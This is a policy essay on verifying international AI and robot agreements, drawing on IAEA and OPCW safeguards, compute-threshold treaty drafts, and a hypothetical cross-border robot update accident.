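The UN Scientific Panel now does much of the commission's job. Only the governance organisation would need inspectors. Combining it with the partnership would be risky, because an agency that distributed AI would have a reason to overlook its faults. The IAEA has had a similar tension since 1957, because its founding statute requires it both to promote nuclear energy and to verify peaceful use.

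*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an agency that would certify countries instead of companies. The agency would check whether a country's own regulators enforce agreed standards on civilian AI, much as ICAO's security audits do for aviation. Certified countries could then refuse imports whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and stop selling those countries advanced chips. A small team could audit many countries this way, but it would rarely inspect a model directly, so a government that protected its leading company might pass.

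The strictest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that thinks AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They measure training by the number of computing operations it uses:

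| Activity | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Report it in advance and accept monitoring |
| A cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Keep it at a declared, monitored site |

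The number of chips in a cluster determines how long a forbidden run would take:

Training time = operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use)

An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs often achieve around 40 percent of that. Sixteen H100s at that rate would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a developer who stayed below the cluster limit could hardly break the training limit in secret. The same chips would reach 10²² operations in 18 days.

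MIRI's proposed limits on training are far below current practice. Even the EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times the level at which MIRI would prohibit training. MIRI concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Its draft is still useful to people who want a milder treaty, because it shows which numbers a verifiable limit on training must specify.

### How atomic safeguards work

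The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept the IAEA's checks on its nuclear material, known as safeguards. The process has five steps:

1. Declaration. The state tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and supplies the design of each facility.
2. Material accounting. Operators record everything that enters or leaves, and the state reports the changes.
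3. Inspection. Inspectors count and weigh items, take samples, and install cameras and seals that show whether anyone moved material between visits.
4. Evaluation. The agency compares its findings with the state's reports, satellite images and trade data.
5. Referral. The director general reports any non-compliance to the 35-member Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct it and reports the case to the UN Security Council.

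The accounting depends on a simple balance:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kilograms of plutonium, receives 400, ships 390 and finishes with 129. One kilogram is missing. To decide how much that matters, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

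The agency also considers how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. It estimates days for plutonium metal, weeks for plutonium oxide and months for plutonium still in spent fuel. It aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, so inspectors check it more often than spent fuel.

Accounting has limits even here. If a large reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore supplements the annual balance at such plants with cameras, seals and frequent samples. Accounting also cannot reveal a plant that the state never declared. After the agency missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War, governments negotiated an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, including at short notice, but only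 in states that accept it.

Enforcement depends on politics. In 1992 the IAEA's samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection, and the IAEA's Board reported it to the Security Council in April 1993. The Council asked North Korea to comply, but did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test. If an AI agency relied on the Security Council for enforcement, the United States and China could each veto action.

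### What would replace plutonium

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements would track advanced chips, because training a frontier model takes many of them and few companies can make them. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the smallest features of the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Chips are also easier to count than plutonium because they are separate items with serial numbers. An inspector who finds 99,000 chips at a site that declared 100,000 knows that 1,000 are missing and can rule out measurement error.

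Larger training runs are harder to hide. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about a month on 100,000 H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed. The site would need roughly 150 megawatts, so satellite images and electricity records could reveal it. Sixteen H100s, by contrast, would fit in an office and need about as much power as ten electric kettles. A treaty that restricted only the largest runs would therefore be much easier to verify than MIRI's, but it would also permit far more.

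Unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls quickly. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that it had halved about every eight months for language models. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10²³ after two years to have the same effect. MIRI's draft would restrict research for this reason. Compliance would be much harder to verify than a stock of chips, because researchers can develop a better training method on a few machines or a whiteboard.

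### What inspectors could check about training

Counting chips does not reveal what their owner does with them. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to check this without constant supervision:

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if any part of the weights changes.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of its training, including the data, the settings and saved copies of the model at intermediate stages.
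3. Inspectors select chips at random and read their fingerprints.
4. They rerun short stretches of the training on a trusted computer, to check that the transcript is genuine and explains the fingerprints.

If a fraction *f* of the chips did secret work, the chance of finding at least one of them in a random sample of *n* is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a developer used 500 of its 10,000 chips for secret work, inspectors who sampled 59 chips would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the 500. Smaller violations require larger samples. If the developer used only 10 chips, inspectors would need to examine about 2,600 to have the same chance, but 10 chips could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time.

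Instruments might also check a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, and measures the round-trip delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow answer does not show that the chip is farther away, since the network may be busy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from such delays.

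Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with six largely independent methods. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, such as programmes for whistleblowers. Using several methods helps because a government that learned to deceive one would still have to deceive the others. But Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested against attack. For now, inspectors could count declared chips, compare the number with manufacturers' sales records and look for large undeclared sites, but they could not confirm with much confidence what a rival state's chips had computed.

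### How the OPCW inspects ordinary industry

Robot factories have more in common with chemical plants than with plutonium stores. Few companies need plutonium, but thousands use chemicals that could also be made into weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore defines a chemical weapon partly by its purpose. A toxic chemical is lawful if its owner intends it for a permitted use and the type and quantity fit that use.

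The Convention then sorts chemicals by danger and sets annual thresholds:

| Chemicals | Example | Declare above | Subject to inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost any production | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2, BZ | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Amiton | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, ingredients | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
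| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Some pesticides | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | Many solvents | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to plants that make, process or consume the chemical, while the thresholds in the last three rows apply to production.

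Inspectors must give at least 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours for plants in the last three rows. They check that the declaration is accurate and that the plant makes no Schedule 1 chemicals. The OPCW typically carries out about 240 industry inspections a year among several thousand eligible sites, so many plants go for years without a visit. This rate is enough to make cheating at a declared plant risky, and it costs industry little.

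A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a "challenge inspection" anywhere in that country. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of the Council's members vote against it within 12 hours. No member is known to have requested one, perhaps because governments fear making a failed accusation or facing a request in return.

### What an inspection of a robot factory could establish

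The clearest precedent for posting inspectors outside a factory to count machines is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Under the treaty, American inspectors monitored the gate of a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia around the clock for 13 years, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same at Magna in Utah. Votkinsk made a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so the Americans installed an X-ray machine at the gate to tell the two apart inside a closed container.

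Inspectors could count humanoids leaving a factory in the same way, and could weigh them or test their strength. But an X-ray would not show whether a robot will stack boxes or attack people, because the hardware may be identical in both cases.

Each factory would declare how many robots of each type it made and which AI models they run. Following the chemical model, the treaty should set lower inspection thresholds for heavier and stronger robots than for light ones. These thresholds would need to be set carefully. On Omdia's estimates for 2025, a treaty requiring inspection of companies that made more than 10,000 humanoids a year would have covered no company. A threshold of 1,000 would have covered AgiBot and Unitree, with UBTech on the borderline.

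A "significant quantity" of robots is much harder to define, because the answer depends on what the treaty is meant to prevent. One robot is enough to injure a worker. An armed force might become worrying at a few thousand machines, roughly the number of soldiers in a brigade. No particular number of robots would mark the start of Davidson and Hadshar's industrial explosion. Any threshold for robots would be a political choice, whereas the figure of eight kilograms for plutonium is a conservative estimate based on the physics of a bomb.

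The greater problem is time. The IAEA's schedule works because turning plutonium into a weapon takes days or weeks, but a fleet of robots can change its behaviour as fast as it can download a new model. Sending a 10-gigabyte model to 10,000 robots over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about 22 hours, and a large cloud provider could do it much faster. If an inspector verified on Monday that a warehouse company owned 10,000 robots, all running the declared model, the count would still be correct on Wednesday, but every robot might be running a different model.

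If inspectors gave the 48 hours' notice that chemical plants get, an owner could replace a forbidden model with the declared one, pass the inspection and then reinstall the forbidden one.

Limits on training compute would not cover the new model either. OpenVLA, a publicly available robot model from 2024, took 14 days to train on 64 A100 chips. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their full speed, the training used just under 10²² operations, not counting the earlier training of OpenVLA's underlying language model. Under MIRI's draft, a company could do the same training on 16 H100s in less than three weeks without reporting it. Newer robot models probably use more compute, but a robot can be dangerous without a frontier model.

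Inspectors would have to verify the robots' software as well as their hardware. To help with this, makers could enter a digital fingerprint of every new model in a shared log that nobody can alter. A protected chip in each robot would block any model missing from the log and record each change. Inspectors would then compare a random sample of robots with the log. The fingerprints would establish which robots had run which version, and when, without revealing the models' weights.

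This would still leave three ways round the system:

- The owner could replace the protected chip, which is easier with a robot than with a sealed container of plutonium, because the owner has the robot to himself between visits.
- If the robot receives its movements from a model in a distant data centre, the company could change that model without touching the robot.
- An approved model might follow a harmful instruction. The fingerprint would be correct and the robot dangerous.

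Even so, a log makes sense for product safety, because most makers are not trying to deceive anyone and a faulty update is a more likely danger than a secret force of military robots. International inspectors are harder to justify at present, because national labour inspectors and product authorities can already enter many of the places where robots are made or used, and governments have not agreed on any limit on the number or use of robots for an international agency to verify. If they did agree to keep certain robots out of their armies, they would need inspectors at barracks more than at factories.

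### Objections and how far the replies go

Inspectors could steal secrets, on their own or for a government. In 1999 American newspapers, citing US officials, reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The danger is greater with AI than with chemicals, because a copy of a model's weights is the whole product, while someone with a photograph of a chemical reactor still has to build one.

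The OPCW's rules for challenge inspections are a partial model for inspecting AI developers without exposing their secrets. The inspected party may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is keeping its commitments. For AI, the inspectors' computer could stay on the developer's premises and report only whether the fingerprints match. Both sides would have to trust that computer. Building one that neither side can secretly alter is still an unsolved research problem, so a treaty should not depend on such a computer yet.

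Negotiation might also take too long, as Spielkamp argues. Diplomats began detailed work on the chemical treaty in 1980, and it took effect in 1997. An AI limit that made sense at the start of such talks would be meaningless by the end. The IAEA was created much faster. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957. But it had few powers at first, and comprehensive safeguards came only in the 1970s, after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI agency could also start with few powers, using common test methods and incident reports, if it could later change its technical thresholds without a new treaty. But it can stay weak, because governments that oppose inspections would have good reason to support an agency without inspectors.

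The United States and China may refuse to take part. Reporter.gr, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly his government would reject any globalist plan to control AI. Many analysts think that a global standards body would have little effect without both governments. The countries pushing hardest for such a body mostly use AI developed elsewhere.

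Those countries do have some power over the supply of chips. The Netherlands and Germany both signed the Call. The Netherlands can stop exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, and Germany makes the optics for them. The two countries are unlikely to use this power against the United States, since ASML needs American parts and both rely on American defence. Import rules of the kind Trager and colleagues propose are more realistic, because the EU already makes foreign companies meet its requirements before they sell there.

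Hostile powers can agree to inspections. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and the United States let each other's inspectors live beside their missile plants because each wanted the other's missiles gone and did not believe its promises. Washington and Beijing might accept inspections for the same reason if both came to fear the AI the other was training. Some American developers already want international rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons and a system of evaluations to monitor progress worldwide. Their support makes an agreement somewhat more likely, but their companies could also gain from rules that newcomers would struggle to meet.

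An international AI agency could also concentrate power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and requires its other members to accept inspections, an arrangement India has always rejected as discriminatory. A limit on training could similarly favor companies that had already trained models above it. They could keep using those models unless the treaty also restricted their use, while everyone else would have to stay below the limit. An agency that knew the location of every advanced chip would also be valuable to any government that gained control of it. Baker and colleagues accept that verification needs protection against such abuse.

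Design can provide some protection. Inspectors should come from several countries, and the agency should be able to detect and report a breach but not switch off chips or robots by itself. The shared log should therefore record robots' updates without controlling whether they are installed. If robots refused every update that lacked the agency's digital signature, anyone who stole or misused the agency's key could block an urgent repair for millions of machines. The unequal effect of a limit on training is harder to remove. Drafters who cannot remove it could start with duties that apply equally to leaders and newcomers, such as independent testing and incident reports, which the signatories of the Call have already endorsed.

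## Extending a mandate to robots: the legal routes and a worked case

A new AI agency that began by handling incident reports could do little about a robot accident unless its mandate covered robots. Many existing bodies have the same problem. Governments can extend a body's mandate or work around it in five ways.

| Route | Precedent | Time taken | Who could block it | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
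| Read an existing text more broadly | ICAO and drones | About a year | A majority of ICAO's Assembly | No member could opt out |
| Amend by tacit acceptance | The polar chapter of SOLAS | Just over two years | More than a third of the parties, or the owners of half the world's merchant tonnage | Parties may object and stay out |
| Add a protocol | The nuclear Additional Protocol | Three and a half years for the model text, then longer for each state | The IAEA's Board, then each state for itself | Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, among others |
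| Pass a Security Council resolution | Resolution 1540 | Seven months | Any of the five permanent members | Nobody, legally |
| Write a separate treaty | The landmine ban | 14 months to signature, 29 to entry into force | More than a third of the states voting | The US, Russia, China and India, among others |

### Reading an old text in a new way

The 1944 Chicago Convention requires a country's special permission before a "pilotless" aircraft may fly over it. According to ICAO, a 2003 conference interpreted that clause as covering both remotely piloted aircraft and aircraft that are "programmed and fully autonomous". ICAO's Assembly endorsed this interpretation in 2004, without states having to ratify it.

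The new reading brought drones within ICAO's remit but did not create safety rules for them. The ICAO Council adopted standards for remotely piloted aircraft nearly 20 years later, in April 2024, according to AIN's *International Skies Open Wider with ICAO's Latest Drone Regulations* (2024).

Treaty law also limits how broadly a text can be interpreted, because interpreters must give words their ordinary meaning in light of the treaty's purpose. The OECD's phrase "physical environments" easily includes a humanoid robot's surroundings, but "wheeled vehicles" can't include a robot with legs.

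Governments can dispute an interpretation of a mandate for decades. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the IAEA's Board confirmed that existing agreements entitled the agency to look for material a state had not declared. The agency then began to assess each state as a whole instead of one facility at a time. Russia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations argues that this approach remains "merely an experiment" until the Board has considered a full report on it.

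### Amending by silence

Amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS, the treaty on safety at sea, needed express acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. IMO's *Conventions* reports that none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances. Under the 1974 version, most technical amendments are accepted unless enough governments object before a deadline, which must be at least a year away. They take effect six months after that deadline. IMO says the whole process usually takes 18 to 24 months.

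Governments have added whole chapters to SOLAS in this way. Chapter XIV, on ships in polar waters, dates from 2014 and took effect on 1 January 2017, according to the legal database i-law.

Tacit acceptance rarely helps to change what a treaty covers. According to the treaty text on i-law, changes to the articles of SOLAS or to Chapter I, which states which ships the rules apply to, still need express acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. The UN vehicle forum has a similar limit, because a single objection blocks an amendment to the 1958 Agreement itself, even though a few objections can't stop a new regulation on cars. The forum could therefore update its rules for driverless vans quickly, but any one party could block an amendment extending the Agreement to walking robots.

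### Adding a protocol

The IAEA needed new legal powers as well as a new reading of its existing agreements. It began a review in December 1993, and by June 1995 it had divided its proposals into those it could carry out under existing agreements and those that needed new authority. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996) reports that the agency started on the first group while states discussed the second. Even measures within its existing authority depended on states' cooperation. The agency sent a questionnaire about nuclear accounting to 59 states and two regional systems, and had 25 replies by the end of July 1996.

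The proposals that needed new authority became the Additional Protocol. Sixty-one states attended the first drafting meeting in July 1996, and the Board approved the model text in May 1997. Each state then had to accept it separately. The United States signed in June 1998, but the protocol did not take effect there until January 2009.

By the end of 2024 the protocol was in force in 143 states, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Excluding the five recognised nuclear powers and India, which have different safeguards agreements, the number was 137. *IAEA6月理事会* (2026), from the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, puts the number at 140 in June 2026. Another 47 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no protocol at the end of 2024, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols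 with the IAEA*. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and applied it provisionally from January 2016 until February 2021.

The IAEA's way of dividing its proposals would work well for robots. AI testing institutes could start examining robot models now, where developers agree. A right to enter robot factories would need a new legal text, which governments could negotiate while the tests go ahead.

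### Using the Security Council

Resolution 1540 requires every UN member to outlaw attempts by non-state groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials for making them. President George W. Bush called for such a resolution in September 2003. The Security Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, and it bound all members without ratification. Pakistan voted in favour but questioned the Council's right to legislate for the whole world. A committee collects states' reports on what they have done to comply, but it cannot inspect or punish them.

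The Council could use the same method to keep armed robots from terrorist groups, but hardly to deal with accidents in hospitals.

### Leaving a blocked forum

In May 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened its rules on landmines but did not ban the mines. That October, Canada invited willing governments to sign a ban by the end of the following year. They negotiated it outside the Convention, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide, and 122 states signed it in December 1997.

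By 1 December 2025, 166 countries had joined the Mine Ban Treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). But the treaty binds only the states that join it, and some of the most important producers have not. Landmine Monitor (2025) lists Russia, India, Myanmar and South Korea as non-members that appear to maintain production capacity. Members can also leave. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025 because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and that Finland and Poland were due to follow in early 2026.

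If the talks on autonomous weapons produce nothing by 2028, supporters of a ban could leave the Convention in the same way. They would probably get a stronger text, but without Russia and perhaps the United States.

### A hypothetical case: 5,000 robots and four countries

In this invented case, a company in country A builds 5,000 humanoid robots. The robots run a model that a different company trained in country B. Warehouses in country C use 3,000 of them, and hospitals in country D use the other 2,000 to carry linen and meals. Only C is in the EU. The accident happens late in 2027, when the EU Machinery Regulation already applies.

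One Monday night, the developer in B sends all 5,000 robots an update that makes them turn faster in tight spaces. By Wednesday night, robots in D's hospital corridors have injured 12 people. The warehouses in C keep workers out of the robots' lanes, so the robots have injured nobody there.

| Body | Does its object clause apply? | What could it demand? | What could it order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace or health authority in D | Yes, for the hospital robots | Hospital records and access to the robots | Hospitals to stop using them |
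| Product authority in C | Yes, for the warehouse robots | Technical documents, and source code if necessary | Correction, withdrawal or recall in C |
| EU AI Office | Only if the model is general-purpose and on the EU market | Documents and access to the model | Restriction or withdrawal of the model in the EU |
| AI testing institute in B | Probably, as advanced AI | Nothing without the developer's consent | Nothing |
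| Council of Europe convention | For public hospitals, if it is in force and D has ratified it | Reports from D's government | Nothing |
| UN Scientific Panel, OECD and WAICO | Yes, as civilian AI | Nothing from either company | Nothing |
| ISO | Its draft standard covers the warehouses but probably not hospital corridors | Nothing | Nothing |
| ITU | Only for the robots' radio links | Nothing about the injuries | Nothing about the injuries |
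| World Trade Organization | Only if D restricts imports and A complains | D's reasons | A finding that D should change its restriction |
| UN vehicle forum, IMO and ICAO | No, since these are not wheeled vehicles, ships or aircraft | Nothing | Nothing |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | No, since these are not weapons | Nothing | Nothing |
| UN Security Council | No, since there is no threat to international peace | Nothing | Nothing |

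Only the authorities in D and the EU could order measures to protect people from these robots, and neither could do so for all 5,000. The World Trade Organization could rule against D, the country where people were hurt, but D would have a strong defence because trade rules allow restrictions that protect human safety and let a government act at once in an emergency.

The outcome would also depend on what the robots do. If they lifted patients instead of carrying linen, many countries would treat them as medical devices. D's medical regulator might then have the power to demand accident reports from the maker.

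Responsibility passes to no one at four points:

1. D can order its hospitals to leave the robots untouched, but no international rule makes the developer in B preserve the old model and its logs.
2. D does not have to warn C. EU law requires the robots' maker to tell C's authority once it has reason to believe the machines are dangerous, but the developer, who knows most about the update, may have no such duty.
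3. No authority can order the developer to restore the old model on all 5,000 robots. B's government could do it only if its own law allowed it, and B has had no accident to investigate.
4. No international rule requires anyone outside the two companies to test the corrected model before hospitals in D start using it.

The missing warning could quickly cause more injuries. Twelve injuries in two days from 2,000 robots is three per 1,000 robots a day. If the warehouses in C let workers into the robots' lanes and had the same injury rate, their 3,000 robots would injure nine people a day.

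Liu describes the general problem as a mismatch among governance functions, not an absence of governance, and this case fits that description well. Several bodies have AI in their remit, and D and C both have authorities that can stop a dangerous machine, but those authorities have no connection to the company that changed the robots' behaviour.

### Three remedies for the same accident

Governments could extend existing product and vehicle rules to robots, give a new AI agency authority over robots, or require countries to share incident reports and updates. The table's judgements about time, cost and consent are estimates.

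| | Extend product and vehicle rules | Create an agency with authority over robots | Require countries to share incidents and updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Robots sold in countries that adopt the rules | Civilian robots in all member states, if the mandate is broad enough | Robots whose model also runs in another member state |
| Effect in the case | Could prevent the injuries | Could reverse the update in every member state | Could protect C, but only after the first injuries in D |
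| Speed | EU requirements due by August 2028; elsewhere it depends on national law | Probably five years or more | Months after a serious accident, otherwise perhaps two years |
| Cost | Moderate, mostly for makers | High | Low |
| Likely consent | Good in countries that already regulate machinery | Poor | Good, if governments cannot use the reports for trade policy |

Of these remedies, only extending product rules is likely to prevent the first injuries without creating a new organisation. A rule like the UN's on car software would have required the maker in A to check the update first, and to go back to the authority if it affected the approval. But the developer bypassed the maker, so the rule would also have to stop robots from accepting updates their maker had not approved. D would benefit only if it adopted the rule, though it could instead refuse robots that did not meet EU requirements.

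Perlo and colleagues warn that new policy could impede safety if it ignores existing frameworks. They also favour industry-led standards to provide clarity until slower laws and international agreements arrive. Their analysis covers the United States, the EU and Britain, so it is less informative about a country like D, which may have few specialists and a weak product authority.

An agency could close all four gaps at once if A, B, C and D all belonged to it. But A and B would have the strongest reasons to stay out, because the agency's orders would apply to their companies. The IAEA needed three and a half years to write the Additional Protocol even though it already had inspectors, laboratories and a Board. An AI agency would first have to set these up. The chemical weapons inspectorate costs its members about 80 million euros a year. Norway helped launch the Call for a new AI institution,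 but its joint statement with Britain mentions robotics without creating any rights or obligations, according to the Cabinet Office text.

A duty to share information about incidents has an encouraging precedent. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union was slow to warn its neighbours. A convention on early notification of nuclear accidents opened for signature that September and entered into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion. States that join must report any accident that may send radiation across a border, including where and when it happened. The convention was easier to accept because it has no inspectors and sets no limits on nuclear power. Without a comparable disaster, governments might take much longer to agree on a similar duty for robots.

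A serious injury by a robot, or its failure to stop on command, could trigger an alert when the same model runs in another member state. D would send the model version to C, A and B within a day. B would have to make the developer preserve its records and give them to the investigation. Ordinary updates should go into a shared log, not the alert system.

A warning protects people only if someone acts on it. Liu counts an official response as substantive only if it takes concrete action, such as changing an enforceable obligation, opening a formal review or delivering material support. Public statements and early consultations do not count. C's authority would therefore need the power to pause the warehouse robots because of injuries in another country.

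The sharing duty should come first, because it takes few resources and would inform the other remedies. Governments that already have the legal power to extend product rules should do so at the same time, since a warning comes too late to protect the first people hurt. Creating an agency with authority over robots can wait until governments agree on a limit for it to enforce.

### The case for leaving robots to national product law

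A single country can control robots more easily than chatbots, because robots have to cross a border, somebody has to buy them, and an inspector can switch them off. The country where people get hurt has the strongest reason to act and knows its own hospitals and warehouses. It can also change its law without asking the United States or China. If different countries try different rules, everyone can learn which ones work.

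D could do a great deal alone. It could make each robot supplier appoint a local representative who is accountable for updates, require hospitals to test a new model on a few robots first, and require the supplier to keep the previous version ready to reinstall. If D had required a week's trial on 20 robots, the same injury rate would have produced an average of about 0.4 injuries instead of 12. But a trial that small would have had about a 66 percent chance of ending without an injury and might have missed the fault, so it would have to count near misses as well.

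National law works less well when the evidence and expertise are abroad. D can threaten to ban the robots, but a developer with few customers there might accept the ban and keep its logs private. If every country also had to approve an urgent repair separately, some hospitals could be left with robots that have a known fault while officials in each country reviewed the same fix.

On balance, national and EU product law should remain the main source of safety requirements and orders. International rules can be limited to requiring governments to warn each other, preserve evidence and help each other obtain it.

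### A checklist for drafting or judging a mandate

The questions about membership, object clause, binding force, information and breaches apply to any mandate. For one that should cover robots, also check these points:

1. Does the object clause describe what the machine can do, without depending on legs, wheels, the word "frontier" or the amount of computing used in training?
2. Does it cover a model that controls the robot from a distant data centre?
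3. Is one named company responsible for every update, including one that another company sends?
4. Can an authority get the model version and logs from abroad, and must the developer preserve them in the meantime?
5. Who must warn other countries, what triggers the warning, and how many hours do they have?
6. Can technical limits change without ratification, and how many governments could stop a change?
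7. If the text excludes military, police, research or household robots, which other rules cover them?
8. Do the countries that build the robots and train their models belong, and if not, can the members make compliance a condition of sale?
9. If an update injured someone tonight, who could stop the other robots tomorrow morning?
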